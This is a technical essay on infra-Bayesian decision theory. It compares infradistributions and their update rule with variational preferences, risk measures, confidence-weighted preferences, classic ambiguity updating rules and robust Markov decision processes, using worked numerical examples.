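| Class | Condition on h | Condition on minimal a-measures |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a · h(f) for a ≥ 0 | b = 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a · h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 |
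| C-additive | h(f + k) = h(f) + k for every constant k | λ = 1 |
| 1-Lipschitz | h(f + k) ≤ h(f) + k for k ≥ 0 | λ ≤ 1 |
| Crisp | h(k + af) = k + a · h(f) for a ≥ 0 and every constant k | λ = 1 and b = 0 |

The conditions on the right imply those in the middle by substitution. For instance, if every mass is 1, adding k to all rewards adds k to every a-measure's value and hence to the minimum. If h satisfies any two of the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive conditions, it is crisp.

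Cohomogeneity is easier to understand in terms of shortfalls from a reward of 1. If λ + b = 1, then

1 − h(f) = max over (λp, b) in H of λ · E_p[1 − f]

so halving an act's shortfall in every state halves the shortfall of its value. The example is cohomogeneous, since λ + b is 1 + 0 for A and 0.6 + 0.4 for B. The rewards (0, 1) fall short by 1 in state 1 and have a value 0.6 below 1. The rewards (0.5, 1) fall short by half as much and have a value 0.3 below 1.

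Whether a functional seems C-additive can depend on the range of rewards considered. If h is defined for all bounded rewards, it is C-additive exactly when h(k) = k for every constant k, because k ≤ λk + b holds for every positive and negative k only if λ = 1. In the example, h(k) = k for every k between 0 and 1, but h(2) = min(2, 1.6) = 1.6, so testing only sure rewards between 0 and 1 would not distinguish h from a C-additive functional.

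### A price for each distribution

C-additive infradistributions correspond to the *variational preferences* of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. They characterised the preferences that rank an act f by

V(f) = min over p of [E_p[u(f)] + c(p)]

where the index c is convex, lower semicontinuous (it never jumps upwards in a limit) and has a minimum of 0. In the game against nature, c(p) is the amount nature must pay the decision maker for choosing p. If c is 0 on a credal set and infinite elsewhere, this is maxmin expected utility. Another choice of c, relative entropy, gives the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent.

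Suppose that every minimal a-measure of an infradistribution H has mass 1. Each is then a distribution p paired with a constant b, and c(p) is the smallest b paired with p. Since H is convex and closed, c is convex and lower semicontinuous, and its minimum is 0 because h(0) = 0. Conversely, given such a c on finitely many states, the pairs (p, b) with b ≥ c(p) satisfy all of Appel's conditions. On an infinite space that isn't compact, the distributions with finite c(p) must also lie in a compact set, a condition that relative entropy can violate.

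In Ellsberg's urn, where black has some probability q between 0 and 2/3, suppose that a bet's value is the minimum over q of its expected payoff plus a penalty of (3/2)(q − 1/3)². A bet that pays 1 on black is worth 1/6, because the minimum is at q = 0, where the expected payoff is 0 and the penalty is 1/6. A bet that pays 1/2 on black is worth 1/8, more than half as much, because the minimum is now at q = 1/6. This decision maker is less cautious when less is at stake, which maxmin expected utility rules out. Adding the same sure reward to two bets still doesn't change which one is preferred.

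With utilities between 0 and 1, choices cannot fully determine c. No act is worth more than 1, so a distribution for which c is 1 or more is never strictly worse than the alternatives, and the effect is the same as if c were infinite. An infradistribution over all bounded rewards therefore contains more information than an agent with bounded utility can use.

The same formula arose in finance from the question of how much capital a bank should hold. A *risk measure* ρ assigns to each uncertain position X the amount of cash that would make it acceptable to a regulator. *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (El Karoui and Ravanelli, 2007) lists the usual axioms: a better position needs no more capital, diversification does not increase risk (ρ is convex), and adding m in cash reduces the requirement by exactly m. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, among others, introduced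 these *convex risk measures* in 2002. The *coherent* risk measures that Artzner and colleagues had proposed earlier also satisfy ρ(aX) = a · ρ(X) for a ≥ 0, so doubling a position doubles its capital requirement.

Every convex risk measure has the form

ρ(X) = max over Q of [E_Q[−X] − α(Q)], with α(Q) = supremum over X of [E_Q[−X] − ρ(X)]

With h = −ρ, the first equation becomes the variational formula and the second becomes the formula for c(m) above. A convex risk measure with ρ(0) = 0 is therefore a C-additive infradistribution with its sign reversed, and if the risk measure is coherent, the infradistribution is crisp. With infinitely many states, Q may be only finitely additive unless ρ meets a further continuity condition. For example, if a position gains 5 in a good year and loses 15 in a bad one, and the probability of a bad year is between 0.1 and 0.3, the worst expected result is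 −1, so the coherent requirement is 1.

### Uncertain interest rates

El Karoui and Ravanelli objected to the cash axiom. The bank sets capital aside today but the position pays later, so subtracting one from the other requires a known interest rate. They kept convexity and monotonicity and replaced the cash axiom by

R(X + m) ≥ R(X) − m for m ≥ 0

A risk measure R is *cash sub-additive* if a unit of money received later reduces today's capital requirement by at most one unit. Penalties on measures with total mass between 0 and 1 characterise these risk measures, and the missing mass represents discounting.

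For h = −R, the new axiom is h(X + m) ≤ h(X) + m, which is equivalent to being 1-Lipschitz when h is monotone. To see that the axiom implies the 1-Lipschitz property, let d be the largest difference between two positions' rewards in any state. Adding d to either position in every state makes it at least as good as the other, and by the axiom this raises its value by at most d, so the two values differ by at most d. A 1-Lipschitz infradistribution is therefore a cash-subadditive risk measure with its sign reversed, provided R(0) = 0 and R(1) = −1.

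The condition R(1) = −1 excludes most cases of interest to El Karoui and Ravanelli. If a sure unit next year is worth somewhere between 0.8 and 1 today, a cautious regulator values it at 0.8, so R(1) = −0.8. Dividing every value by 0.8 restores h(1) = 1 and keeps the ranking of positions, but masses between 0.8 and 1 become masses between 1 and 1.25. The resulting homogeneous infradistribution is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

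The same rescaling works in general. If h is any infradistribution and L ≥ 1 is its Lipschitz constant, then −h/L is a cash-subadditive risk measure that ranks acts exactly as h does. Conversely, if R is cash-subadditive with R(0) = 0 and R(1) < 0, then R(X)/R(1) is monotone, concave and Lipschitz, and equals 0 at X = 0 and 1 at X = 1. With finitely many states, the two theories therefore contain the same functionals up to sign and scale, although the condition on R(1) excludes some risk measures. One of El Karoui and Ravanelli's examples, the premium of a put option that covers a firm's losses, is zero for any position that cannot lose money, so R(1) = R(0) and no rescaling can turn it into an infradistribution.

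Appel counted the extra data in a-measures, and the update rule they make possible, among the theory's main innovations. The functionals had appeared in the finance literature thirteen years earlier, with penalties on measures of mass below one instead of Appel's constants, so any novelty must come from how the infra-Bayesian agent uses them.

### Degrees of confidence

Appel was unsure what a measure with a mass above one could mean. Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro had published an answer in 2009, which Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Maxmin weighted expected utility*, explain and simplify. In their model, a function φ gives each distribution a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and an act with nonnegative utilities is worth

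min over p with φ(p) ≥ α₀ of E_p[u(f)]/φ(p)

Dividing by a small φ(p) makes the expected utility larger and less likely to be the minimum, so a distribution in which the decision maker has little confidence has less influence. Each term is the value of an a-measure with no constant and mass 1/φ(p), which is 1.25 when the confidence is 0.8. These preferences therefore correspond to homogeneous infradistributions.

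Such decision makers like to smooth an uncertain act with a sure gain, which can raise the act's value by more than the gain itself. Suppose there are two measures, with masses (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 1) on two states, both with constant 0. The rewards (1, 0) are then worth 0.2. Adding 1 in both states gives (2, 1) and raises the value by 1.2, to 1.4. Under maxmin expected utility, the increase would be exactly 1.

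The threshold α₀ keeps the masses from exceeding 1/α₀, and Appel's Lipschitz condition also bounds them. Halpern and Leung think it unnatural to ignore a distribution just because its confidence is low, and they characterise the rule without a threshold. In one of their examples, φ(p) is the square root of the probability of state 1. An act that pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2 is worth α₀ with a threshold and 0 without one. Without the threshold, the masses are unbounded and the functional is not Lipschitz. Appel's original definition for rewards between 0 and 1 required only uniform continuity and would admit this functional, but his later definition would not.

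Halpern and Leung also show that the confidence numbers have no meaning apart from the multiplier they produce. If one replaces 1/φ by 1/φ², or by many other decreasing functions, a different φ gives the same preferences. This favours the infra-Bayesian notation, which records the multiplier as a mass and has no term for confidence.

This interpretation depends on the sign of the utility. A multiplier above one makes a positive expected utility less likely to be the minimum but a negative one more likely. In the example with masses (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 1), a sure loss of 1 has a value of −1.2, which comes from the less credible distribution. Halpern and Leung conclude that with utilities of both signs, a sensible multiplier would have to depend on the utility as well as on the distribution. Homogeneous infradistributions are also defined for negative rewards, but their multipliers no longer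 express confidence there.

For utilities that are never positive, Halpern and Leung multiply by the confidence directly, so the masses are at most one. If the best reward is 1, then f − 1 is never positive, and their rule ranks acts by

h(f) = 1 + min over p of φ(p) · E_p[f − 1]

This is the cohomogeneous class. Each distribution p contributes an a-measure with mass φ(p) and constant 1 − φ(p). In the example at the start of the section, the agent has full confidence in equal probabilities and confidence 0.6 in the hypothesis that state 1 is certain. Infra-Bayesian texts that work with losses similarly describe such an object as a fuzzy set of distributions.

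Chateauneuf and Faro require the certainty-independence axiom to hold only for mixtures with the worst outcome, and Halpern and Leung's rule for nonpositive utilities requires it only for mixtures with the best. The first restriction is the same as homogeneity, which scales rewards towards 0, and the second is the same as cohomogeneity, which scales them towards 1. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, an earlier paper by Halpern and Leung (2013), applied such weights to regret instead of utility.

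### Where the whole class belongs

The broadest relevant family in economics consists of *uncertainty-averse preferences*. Cerreia Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, define them as complete, transitive, monotone and convex, where convexity is the uncertainty aversion of Gilboa and Schmeidler. The general formula is

V(f) = min over p of G(E_p[u(f)], p)

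where G never decreases when expected utility rises. To write an infradistribution in this form, one can group its a-measures by their distribution p and let G(t, p) be the smallest value of λt + b among the a-measures (λp, b). In the example, G(t, p) is t for equal probabilities and 0.6t + 0.4 when state 1 is certain.

Monotonicity in the economists' sense also requires that a larger sure reward always have a larger value. An infradistribution with the a-measures (2p, 0) and (0, 1) violates this condition, because sure rewards of 0.5 and 1 both have the value 1. Every 1-Lipschitz infradistribution satisfies it for rewards between 0 and 1, because a sure reward k in that range has the value h(k) = k.

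Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, uses a formula that shows what the mass does to behaviour:

V(f) = min over p of [E_p[u(f)] + c(E_p[u(f)], p)]

Nature's penalty for choosing a distribution now depends on how well off the decision maker is. For an a-measure (λp, b), the penalty at expected utility t is b − (1 − λ)t. If λ is above one, the penalty rises with t, so richer decision makers are less cautious, as in Xue's model. If λ is one, the penalty is constant and the preferences are variational. If λ is below one, the penalty falls as t rises, so richer decision makers are more cautious, which is why adding 0.5 to the rewards (0, 0.5) in the first example raised their value by only 0.45. Xue's pattern seems more natural for people, so the cohomogeneous class is a doubtful description of human choice, although Appel favoured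 it because it behaves well under updating.

Not every uncertainty-averse preference comes from an infradistribution. Suppose someone ranks acts by f₁/(2 − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are an act's rewards in two states, each between 0 and 1. Acts of equal value lie on a straight line, so mixing two equally good acts makes no difference, and the preference is convex. These lines all meet at (0, 2), so any function that represents the ranking must be steeper along the parts of each line nearer that point, where the lines are closer together. But a smooth concave function that is constant along a line segment has the same slope everywhere inside it. So no concave functional, and hence no infradistribution, can represent this ranking.

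| Infradistributions | Counterpart | Conditions for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Maxmin expected utility; coherent risk measures | h = −ρ in finance |
| C-additive | Variational preferences; convex risk measures | h = −ρ and ρ(0) = 0 in finance |
| Homogeneous | Chateauneuf and Faro's confidence preferences | Nonnegative rewards, masses of at least 1 with an upper bound |
| Cohomogeneous | Halpern and Leung's rule for nonpositive utilities | Rewards of at most 1, masses of at most 1 |
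| 1-Lipschitz | Cash-subadditive risk measures | h = −R, R(0) = 0 and R(1) = −1 |
| All | Cash-subadditive risk measures, rescaled | R(0) = 0 and R(1) < 0 |
| All with strictly increasing values for sure rewards | Some of the uncertainty-averse preferences | Values must be concave on some scale |

These matches assume finitely many states. Economics seems to have no established axioms for exactly the rankings that infradistributions produce, a class broader than the variational and confidence models but narrower than all uncertainty-averse preferences. Finance seems to have no name for the cohomogeneous class, perhaps because market gains and losses have no natural upper limit from which to measure a shortfall.

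## Was the infra-Bayesian update rule already known?

A-measures include a constant to handle updating on evidence. An agent with a credal set can update by conditioning every member of the set on the observed event, which economists call *full Bayesian updating*. But if the agent then follows the maximin rule, it may depart from the plan it made beforehand, as in Gamma-minimax problems.

Diffractor and Vanessa show this with two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". COPY gives a reward of 1 if the word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives a reward of 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says. After heads, it gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

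| Policy | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The other two policies guarantee no more than 0.25, so the best plan is to say "tails" every time. Now suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so conditioning leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both replies earn 0 in the worst case, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. One reader of the founding post pointed out that a small change would make the agent prefer to abandon the plan. If saying "heads" after the coin lands heads earned 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS, the best plan would still be to say "tails" every time, but the conditioned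 agent would prefer "heads" because its worst case would be 0.1 instead of 0.

The plan was good because the two branches hedge each other. Saying "tails" after heads earns nothing in COPY, but COPY is also where the agent does best after tails. Conditioning on heads discards the tails branch, so the good result there no longer offsets the bad one after heads.

### Keeping account of the excluded branch

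The infra-Bayesian update records what the agent would have earned in the branches the evidence has ruled out. It first restricts each measure to the observed event without scaling it back up, so the mass reflects how probable the event was. It then adds the expected reward from the excluded branches to the constant. For an agent that would have said "tails" after tails, this gives the following a-measures.

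| | Mass on heads | Constant | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The worst cases are the values that the two policies had before the toss, so the agent says "tails", as planned.

Both numbers are necessary. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Full Bayesian updating treats the two alike, although the first gave the observation fifty times the probability. Restricting the measures without adding a constant would be even worse, because the second measure's values would shrink to almost nothing and it would nearly always be the minimum. With the constant included, a distribution does not become the minimum merely because most of its reward came from outcomes that the observation ruled out.

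The last step rescales the values so that they again run from 0 to 1 for sure rewards of 0 and 1. Let E be the observed event, and let f_E g stand for rewards f if E occurs and g otherwise. If h is the original infradistribution and g gives the planned rewards outside E, the updated value of f is

[h(f_E g) − h(0_E g)] / [h(1_E g) − h(0_E g)]

In the example, h(0_E g) = 0.25 and h(1_E g) = 0.75, so "heads" is now worth (0.25 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0 and "tails" is worth (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. If h is an ordinary probability distribution, g cancels and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. The update fails when the denominator is 0, which means that what happens inside E doesn't affect the worst-case value.

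For other infradistributions, g does not cancel. Suppose the agent had planned to say "heads" after tails. The constants would then be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, and after heads the worst case would be 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails". The agent would now say "heads", which is the best it can do given the rest of that plan. Two agents with the same hypothesis and the same evidence can therefore act differently because they had different plans for what to do if the coin landed the other way. This violates what economists call *consequentialism*, the requirement that preferences after E depend only on what can still happen.

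### The rules of 1993

In an online discussion after the theory's publication, Kosoy wrote that the correct update rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. She said that they treat beliefs as rankings of actions and do not use a-measures or concave functionals, but that the result is equivalent.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains the 1993 approach. Savage's sure-thing principle makes it easy to define preferences given E: compare two acts that agree outside E, and it does not matter what they pay there. Without the principle it does matter, so Gilboa and Schmeidler fix an act g and define

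f is at least as good as f′ given E exactly when f_E g is at least as good as f′_E g

A short calculation confirms Kosoy's statement. In the infra-Bayesian formula, only h(f_E g) depends on f. The formula then subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, which doesn't change the order of the acts, so the two rules rank all acts identically when they use the same g. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked with Choquet preferences, which do not include the maxmin preference in Appel's example, but their definition uses only the original ranking, so it extends to any preference.

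The two theories differ in their choice of g. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured letting g be the best possible prize, so that the agent acts as if everything would have gone perfectly had E not occurred. They thought this suited a pessimist. For preferences that both a convex capacity and a credal set can represent, the rule keeps only the priors that gave E the highest probability and conditions them on E. It then coincides with the Dempster–Shafer rule from the theory of belief functions. Letting g be the worst prize gives an "optimistic" rule.

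An urn example shows how the older rules compare with the infra-Bayesian update. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version of Ellsberg's urn. With the colours changed to match the earlier example, red has probability 1/3 and black has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Before betting on red or black, the bettor learns whether the ball is yellow. A yellow ball pays 0 in the first problem and 1 in the second. The best plan is to bet on red in the first problem, where the worst-case expected payoff is 1/3 for red and 1/4 for black, and on black in the second, where it is 2/3 for black and 7/12 for red. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) gives formulas for the older rules. The formulas yield these values after the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow.

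| Update | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic rule | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Dempster–Shafer rule | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Full Bayesian updating | 4/9 | 3/7 |
| Infra-Bayesian, if yellow pays 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Infra-Bayesian, if yellow pays 1 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

The infra-Bayesian update matches the optimistic rule in one problem and the Dempster–Shafer rule in the other, so it follows the best plan in both. Each older rule departs from the best plan in one of the two problems.

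Neither extreme choice of g helps with COPY and REVERSE HEADS. If the tails branch pays 1 in both environments, both replies have a worst case of 0.5 before rescaling, and if it pays 0, both have a worst case of 0. The agent is indifferent again, because both choices remove the difference between the environments in the excluded branch, which had broken the tie. For the agent to follow the plan, g must be what the plan would have paid in that branch.

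That step also predates infra-Bayesianism. Mark Machina proposed it in 1989 for lotteries with known odds. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, Machina and Schmeidler extended it to acts in 1992, defining preferences after E by holding the originally chosen act fixed outside E. This ranks acts exactly as the infra-Bayesian update does. Kosoy is therefore right that the rule was known, but the 1992 paper is a closer precedent than the one she names.

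### What the a-measures add

Applying the 1992 rule to a credal set may not produce another credal set, which gave economists a reason not to use the rule this way. Suppose that after heads the agent could also stay silent, for a reward of 0 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. With the tails branch included, silence has a worst case of 0.5. Saying "tails", which earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, has the same worst case, while a reply that earned 0 in both environments would have a worst case of only 0.25. No credal set produces this ranking. With a credal set, halving an act's rewards halves its lower expectation. Silence earns half as much as "tails" in each environment, so the two could be equally good only if both were worth 0, and then they would be no better than earning nothing.

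Hanany and Klibanoff use their urn example to prove more generally that no update rule that always yields maxmin preferences can preserve the planned ranking of all available acts that agree with the plan outside E. In *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, Gumena and Savochkin call a class of preferences dynamically stable if updating can respect earlier plans without leaving the class. They show that the maxmin class is not stable and that its stable subsets contain only expected utility preferences. They also show that the stable subsets of variational preferences contain only Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences.

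Infradistributions avoid the difficulty because the class is large enough to contain the results of updating. A monotone, concave, Lipschitz functional keeps those properties when the rewards outside E are fixed, and rescaling then turns it into an infradistribution unless the denominator is 0. An agent can therefore update repeatedly without leaving the class. It also doesn't need to remember the reward its plan would have received in each excluded state, because one constant for each measure summarizes all the relevant information about those rewards.

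The same formalism gives a version of Bayes' theorem for a prior over several hypotheses. Each hypothesis updates separately, and its weight is multiplied by

h(1_E g) − h(0_E g)

which for a single distribution is the probability of E. In general it measures how much of the agent's reward is at stake in E. Suppose one hypothesis states that a coin is fair and another that its probability of heads is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and each has weight 1/2. After heads, the fair-coin hypothesis has its weight multiplied by 0.5. The multiplier for the vague hypothesis is 0.2 if the agent would have earned 0 after tails, and 0.8 if it would have earned 1. The weight of the vague hypothesis therefore falls to 2/7 in one case and rises to 8/13 in the other, on identical evidence. These weights serve the plan, and it would be a mistake to read them as degrees of belief in the hypotheses. A hypothesis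 under which nothing in E matters drops out altogether.

Kosoy attached less importance to the update rule than Appel did. In the discussion where she credited Gilboa and Schmeidler, she again said the main novelty was the link between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning, together with its consequences, such as how the agent behaves towards others that predict it. She doubted that the theory's guarantees required a good update rule, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. This fits her remark on AXRP that an agent with ordinary credal sets can choose its whole policy in advance and follow it. Such an agent never has to update. The a-measures matter when an agent works out its actions as it goes.

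### Enlarging the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider's 2003 theory of *recursive multiple priors* restricts the sets of priors an agent may have so that full Bayesian updating agrees with the agent's earlier plans. A set is *rectangular* with respect to an event E if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probability of E from one prior, the probabilities conditional on E from a second, and those conditional on not-E from a third. The worst case can then be computed backwards, first within each branch and then across the branches, so outcomes in one branch cannot hedge against those in another.

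The set containing COPY, REVERSE HEADS and their mixtures is not rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding environments that behave like COPY after one result and like REVERSE HEADS after the other. Always saying "tails" then has a worst case of 0 after heads and 0.5 after tails, for an average of 0.25. Matching the coin has the same worst case. The plan and the later choice now agree, but only because the agent has lost the guarantee of 0.5 that made the plan attractive.

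In the urn example, making the set rectangular loses information. The probability that the ball is not yellow (7/12 to 3/4) and the probability of red given that it is not yellow (4/9 to 4/7) can then vary independently, so red can have any probability from 7/27 to 3/7, although the bettor knows that it is 1/3. When yellow also pays 1, the bettor now plans to bet on red, because its worst-case expected payoff is 7/12, against 4/7 for the alternative, and Ellsberg's pattern disappears. The set must also be rectangular with respect to a sequence of observations fixed in advance, and the theory does not cover other events. This restriction is reasonable where nature chooses afresh at each step, but less so for an urn that someone filled once.

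The two-ranking theory of Gilboa and colleagues derives the maximin rule from a unanimity ranking. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) obtains a rectangular set of priors by revising that ranking. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2023) find a similar condition for a theory that averages over priors instead of taking the worst, although it holds only in a narrow set of cases.

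### Choosing which priors to update

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original credal set and condition only some of its members. They require the chosen act to remain at least as good as every available act that agrees with it outside E, which is a weaker requirement than Machina and Schmeidler's. In the urn, this allows any closed interval of probabilities for red between 1/2 and 4/7 when yellow pays 0, and between 4/9 and 1/2 when yellow pays 1. The bettor follows the plan in both problems and still has a credal set afterwards.

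However, the surviving priors depend on the available options as well as on the plan. Suppose the agent is also offered a third bet that pays 19/36 on either red or black. This bet is not the best choice in either problem, but the agent must now reject it after the announcement as well, and the permitted intervals shrink to 19/36–4/7 and 4/9–17/36. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that some dependence on the options is unavoidable if the agent is to condition maxmin preferences and keep to its plans. The infra-Bayesian update depends only on the plan's rewards outside E and preserves the complete ranking of the remaining acts, but it leaves the maxmin class. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008) extends Hanany and Klibanoff's approach to variational and other preferences.

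### Living with the reversal

Marciano Siniscalchi's *consistent planning* allows preferences to change but assumes that the agent foresees the changes. The agent works backwards, predicts what it will want at each later point, and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. If yellow pays 1 and the bettor uses full Bayesian updating, it knows that it will choose red after hearing "not yellow". It therefore can't follow the plan to bet on black, worth 2/3, and has to settle for 7/12. The bettor would pay up to 1/12 not to hear the announcement, so consistent planning gives up the principle that free information never hurts.

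In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) also work backwards and let preferences after E depend only on what can still happen. Their agents may care about when uncertainty resolves, even if the final rewards are the same.

Walley's *generalised Bayes rule* is full Bayesian updating expressed in prices. If every prior gives E a positive probability, the updated lower expectation of f is the number μ for which

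lower expectation of f_E μ = μ

so the rule fills the excluded branch with the value of the very act under evaluation. For the bet on red, μ is 4/9, because the lowest value of 1/3 + (4/9) · P(yellow) is 1/3 + (4/9)(1/4) = 4/9. Since the filling differs from act to act, the rule does not compare acts against a common background, which is why it can contradict the plan. Pires derives the rule from a similar condition on preferences and defends it as the cautious choice: an agent should not reject a prior unless it is sure that the prior is wrong. She concedes that it keeps priors that gave the evidence a tiny probability. Hill (2022) proposes a more general rule that includes both full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating as special cases.

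Walley's rule also produces *dilation*, in which a probability becomes less precise whatever the agent observes. With Raiffa's coin, the chance of winning is exactly 1/2 before the toss. After heads it is the unknown probability of green, and after tails it is the unknown probability of yellow, so either result widens it from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. A bettor who reconsiders the bet after the toss therefore goes back to white, with its known 49% chance.

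An infra-Bayesian agent does not switch. If green has probability q, then the measure for the heads branch has mass 1/2 and the constant is (1 − q)/2, the expected reward from betting on yellow after tails. Betting on green is worth q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q, while switching to white is worth 0.245 in the worst case. Rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0.49. The 1 is not the agent's chance of winning, which is q and could be anything.

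The reader who sharpened Appel's example asked why the agent should listen to its earlier self, and whether it should stay with green depends on the answer. Kosoy replied that learning guarantees are stated from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with the prior. She allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that learns from its own computations and whose earlier self has reason to trust its later reasoning more. Her argument is convincing for an agent that has to carry out a policy, but Walley's answer, that the toss has revealed nothing about the urn, is more informative for someone who wants to know how likely green is now that the coin has landed.

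## Is an infra-Bayesian Markov decision process a robust Markov decision process?

An agent with a rectangular set of priors can plan backwards from its last decision and will never want to change the plan later. Operations researchers use the same property in the *robust Markov decision process*, a model for controlling systems whose dynamics they know only roughly. If nature can choose any of the allowed transition probabilities in every state and after every action, this model is the same as the infra-Bayesian decision process built from credal sets.

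### Planning when the transitions are uncertain

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent sees the state s and picks an action a. The next state s′ follows a distribution P(s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy may use the whole history, but a *stationary* policy looks only at the current state. With finitely many states and actions, some stationary, deterministic policy is always optimal. The value v(s) of starting in state s and acting optimally satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

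v(s) = max over a of E_P(s,a)[r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)]

Gelb's *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* uses an example about Sumatran tigers, which are either extant or extinct. Each year a conservation group can manage the population, by fighting poachers, or do nothing. If it does nothing, the yearly risk of extinction is between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well the tigers' habitats connect, which is hard to estimate. Suppose that managing costs 0.2 a year and leaves a risk of 0.05, that extinction costs 1 in every later year, and that γ is 0.9. (Gelb works with losses and largest expected losses, hence "supra". In terms of rewards, Gelb's supra-MDP becomes an infra-MDP.)

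Extinction is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If the group never does anything and the yearly risk is p, the value v of a surviving population satisfies v = 0.9 · [−10p + (1 − p)v], so v = −9p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

| Policy | Yearly risk of extinction | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, best case | 0.08 | −4.19 |
| Manage | 0.05 | −4.48 |
| Do nothing, worst case | 0.2 | −6.43 |

The maximin rule chooses managing, although doing nothing would be better if the risk were below about 0.09. With Gelb's own figure of 0.06 for the risk under management, managing is worth −4.81 and the rule still chooses it.

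A robust MDP replaces the transition model P with a set of models. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward under the worst model in the set. In the basic version, the same model applies at every step. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

### Two kinds of rectangular set

A set of models is *rectangular by state and action* if nature can choose the distribution for each pair (s, a) from a set C(s, a) independently of its choices for other pairs. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the theory of these sets in 2005. In 2013, Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem studied a weaker condition, *rectangularity by state*, in which nature's choices in different states are independent but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked.

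An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how a set of models can be rectangular by state but not by state and action. An agent faces a machine with two buttons, of which exactly one works. Pressing the working button leads to a state that gives a reward of 1, and pressing the other leads to a state that gives a reward of 0. Either way, the agent then returns to the machine. The set contains two models, one for each button that might work. They differ only in what happens at the machine, so the set is rectangular by state. It is not rectangular by state and action, because it would then have to include a model in which both buttons fail.

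### The robust Bellman equation

For a set that is rectangular by state and action, the Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of min over p in C(s, a) of E_p[r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)]

Let T be the operation that takes a guess v and returns the right-hand side of the equation. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the expectations on the right differ by at most γd for every action and every distribution. Taking a minimum and then a maximum cannot widen this gap. Each application of T therefore reduces the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so T is a *contraction*. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the equation has exactly one solution v*, and repeatedly applying T to any guess converges to it. In the tiger example, if the first guess is −10 for extinct and 0 for extant, the value for extant becomes −0.65, then −1.21, and after 30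 rounds is within 0.05 of −4.48.

The value v*(s) is the most the agent can guarantee from state s. If the agent takes a maximising action in every state, then whatever distribution nature picks from C(s, a), the expected reward plus the discounted v* of the next state is at least v*(s). Applying this at every step shows that the agent's expected total discounted reward is at least v*(s), even if nature chooses each distribution in response to the history. If nature instead picks a minimising distribution for every pair (s, a), the same reasoning shows that no policy can earn more than v*(s).

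The agent's policy is therefore optimal, and it is stationary, deterministic and the same for every starting state. Nature gains nothing by varying its choices. The sets C(s, a) need not be convex, but they must contain their minimising distributions. The second inequality requires rectangularity, because nature's separate minimising choices must together form one model in the set. Without rectangularity, the agent is still guaranteed v*, but it may be able to do better.

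If the set is only rectangular by state, nature must choose the distributions for all actions before it knows which one the agent will take. The agent can then benefit from randomising, as in Wald's theory, so the maximum runs over mixed actions. According to the 2013 theorem, as restated in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), stationary randomised policies are enough but deterministic ones may not be. This theorem does need convexity. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even when all the data are whole numbers and simple fractions. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the agent should take the first action with probability √3 − 1.

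The button machine shows how much the shape of the set matters. With γ = 0.9, the agent can guarantee the following total rewards.

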